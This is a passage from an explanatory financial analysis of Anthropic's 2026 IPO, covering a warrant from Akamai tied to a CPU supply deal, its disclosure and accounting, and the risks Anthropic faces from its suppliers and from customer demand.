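Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, the day its registration took effect, and chose to list on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT" (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares offered, and Anthropic sold the rest. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) cites a CNBC report that it was the largest public offering ever by initial proceeds. The warrant's estimated value on 9 November was less than 0.02% of Anthropic's valuation of near $1.5 trillion at the offering price.

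*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November, with its partners' filings from 2026. Together, these documents describe 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but only four are named on both sides. The prospectus does not name Akamai, although Akamai's filings name Anthropic. It therefore contains no identifiable discussion of the Akamai warrant, its accounting or a conflict of interest arising from it. Anthropic could still have included the warrant in a total or described it without naming Akamai.

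The omission may be innocent. A prospectus has to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a warrant worth a few hundred million dollars is probably not material for Anthropic. The accounts in the October version also ended on 30 June, almost three months before Akamai issued the warrant. The $11.6 billion commitment is harder to call immaterial, though it is also small compared with the total.

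US accounting rules generally treat equity that a customer receives from its supplier as a reduction in the cost of its purchases. Anthropic would therefore probably deduct the warrant's initial value from its computing costs over time. It might also have to revalue the warrant each quarter and report the change as a gain or loss, even though Akamai keeps using the value from the grant date. Few investors would notice that change next to the much larger ones in Anthropic's accounts. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion to Anthropic revaluing its own notes as its stock rose. That is nearly 500 times the fall in the warrant's estimated value between 24 September and 9 November.

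Any profit from the warrant belongs to Anthropic, which its shareholders own, so the warrant doesn't create an obvious conflict between them. A conflict would be more likely if someone at Anthropic who helped choose Akamai personally owned Akamai shares. Anthropic would also have a problem if it favoured a worse offer from Akamai to protect the warrant, but given the sums involved, that wouldn't be worthwhile.

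### Depending on Akamai after the warrant lapses

If Akamai's shares stay below $111.33, Anthropic can let the warrant expire and lose no cash, but it will still need Akamai to deliver the CPUs. Anthropic relies on other companies to finance and build most of its capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

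Two of Anthropic's other suppliers show how this can go wrong. Lambda missed a deadline for a lease, which may let Anthropic terminate its $34.9 billion contract, and the Nscale commitment depends on financing that nobody has yet found, according to Patience. A right to terminate would spare Anthropic from paying for machines it doesn't get, but Anthropic would still be short of computing capacity.

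Akamai is an established company with profits and cash, so it seems a safer supplier than a young cloud company that still has to find funding. But the project is very large for a company of Akamai's size. *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* gives its quarterly profit as $117.1 million, and the $5.5 billion of equipment would cost about 47 times that. Operating cash flow, at about $1.3 billion a year, is a better guide to what Akamai can afford, but covering the equipment would still take more than four years of it.

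The warrant does not protect Anthropic against these risks. If Akamai ran short of money or delivered very late, its shares would probably fall, and the warrant would lose value just when Anthropic needed to pay for replacement capacity. Penalties for late delivery would protect Anthropic better, although Akamai might be unable to pay them if it were in serious trouble.

Anthropic also bears the risk that its own customers will want less computing. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than it promised Akamai in the September order alone. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic's yearly revenue must grow to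 hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments. If demand for AI fell sharply instead, Anthropic could be paying Akamai for idle CPUs while Akamai's share price was too low for the warrant to offset any of the cost.
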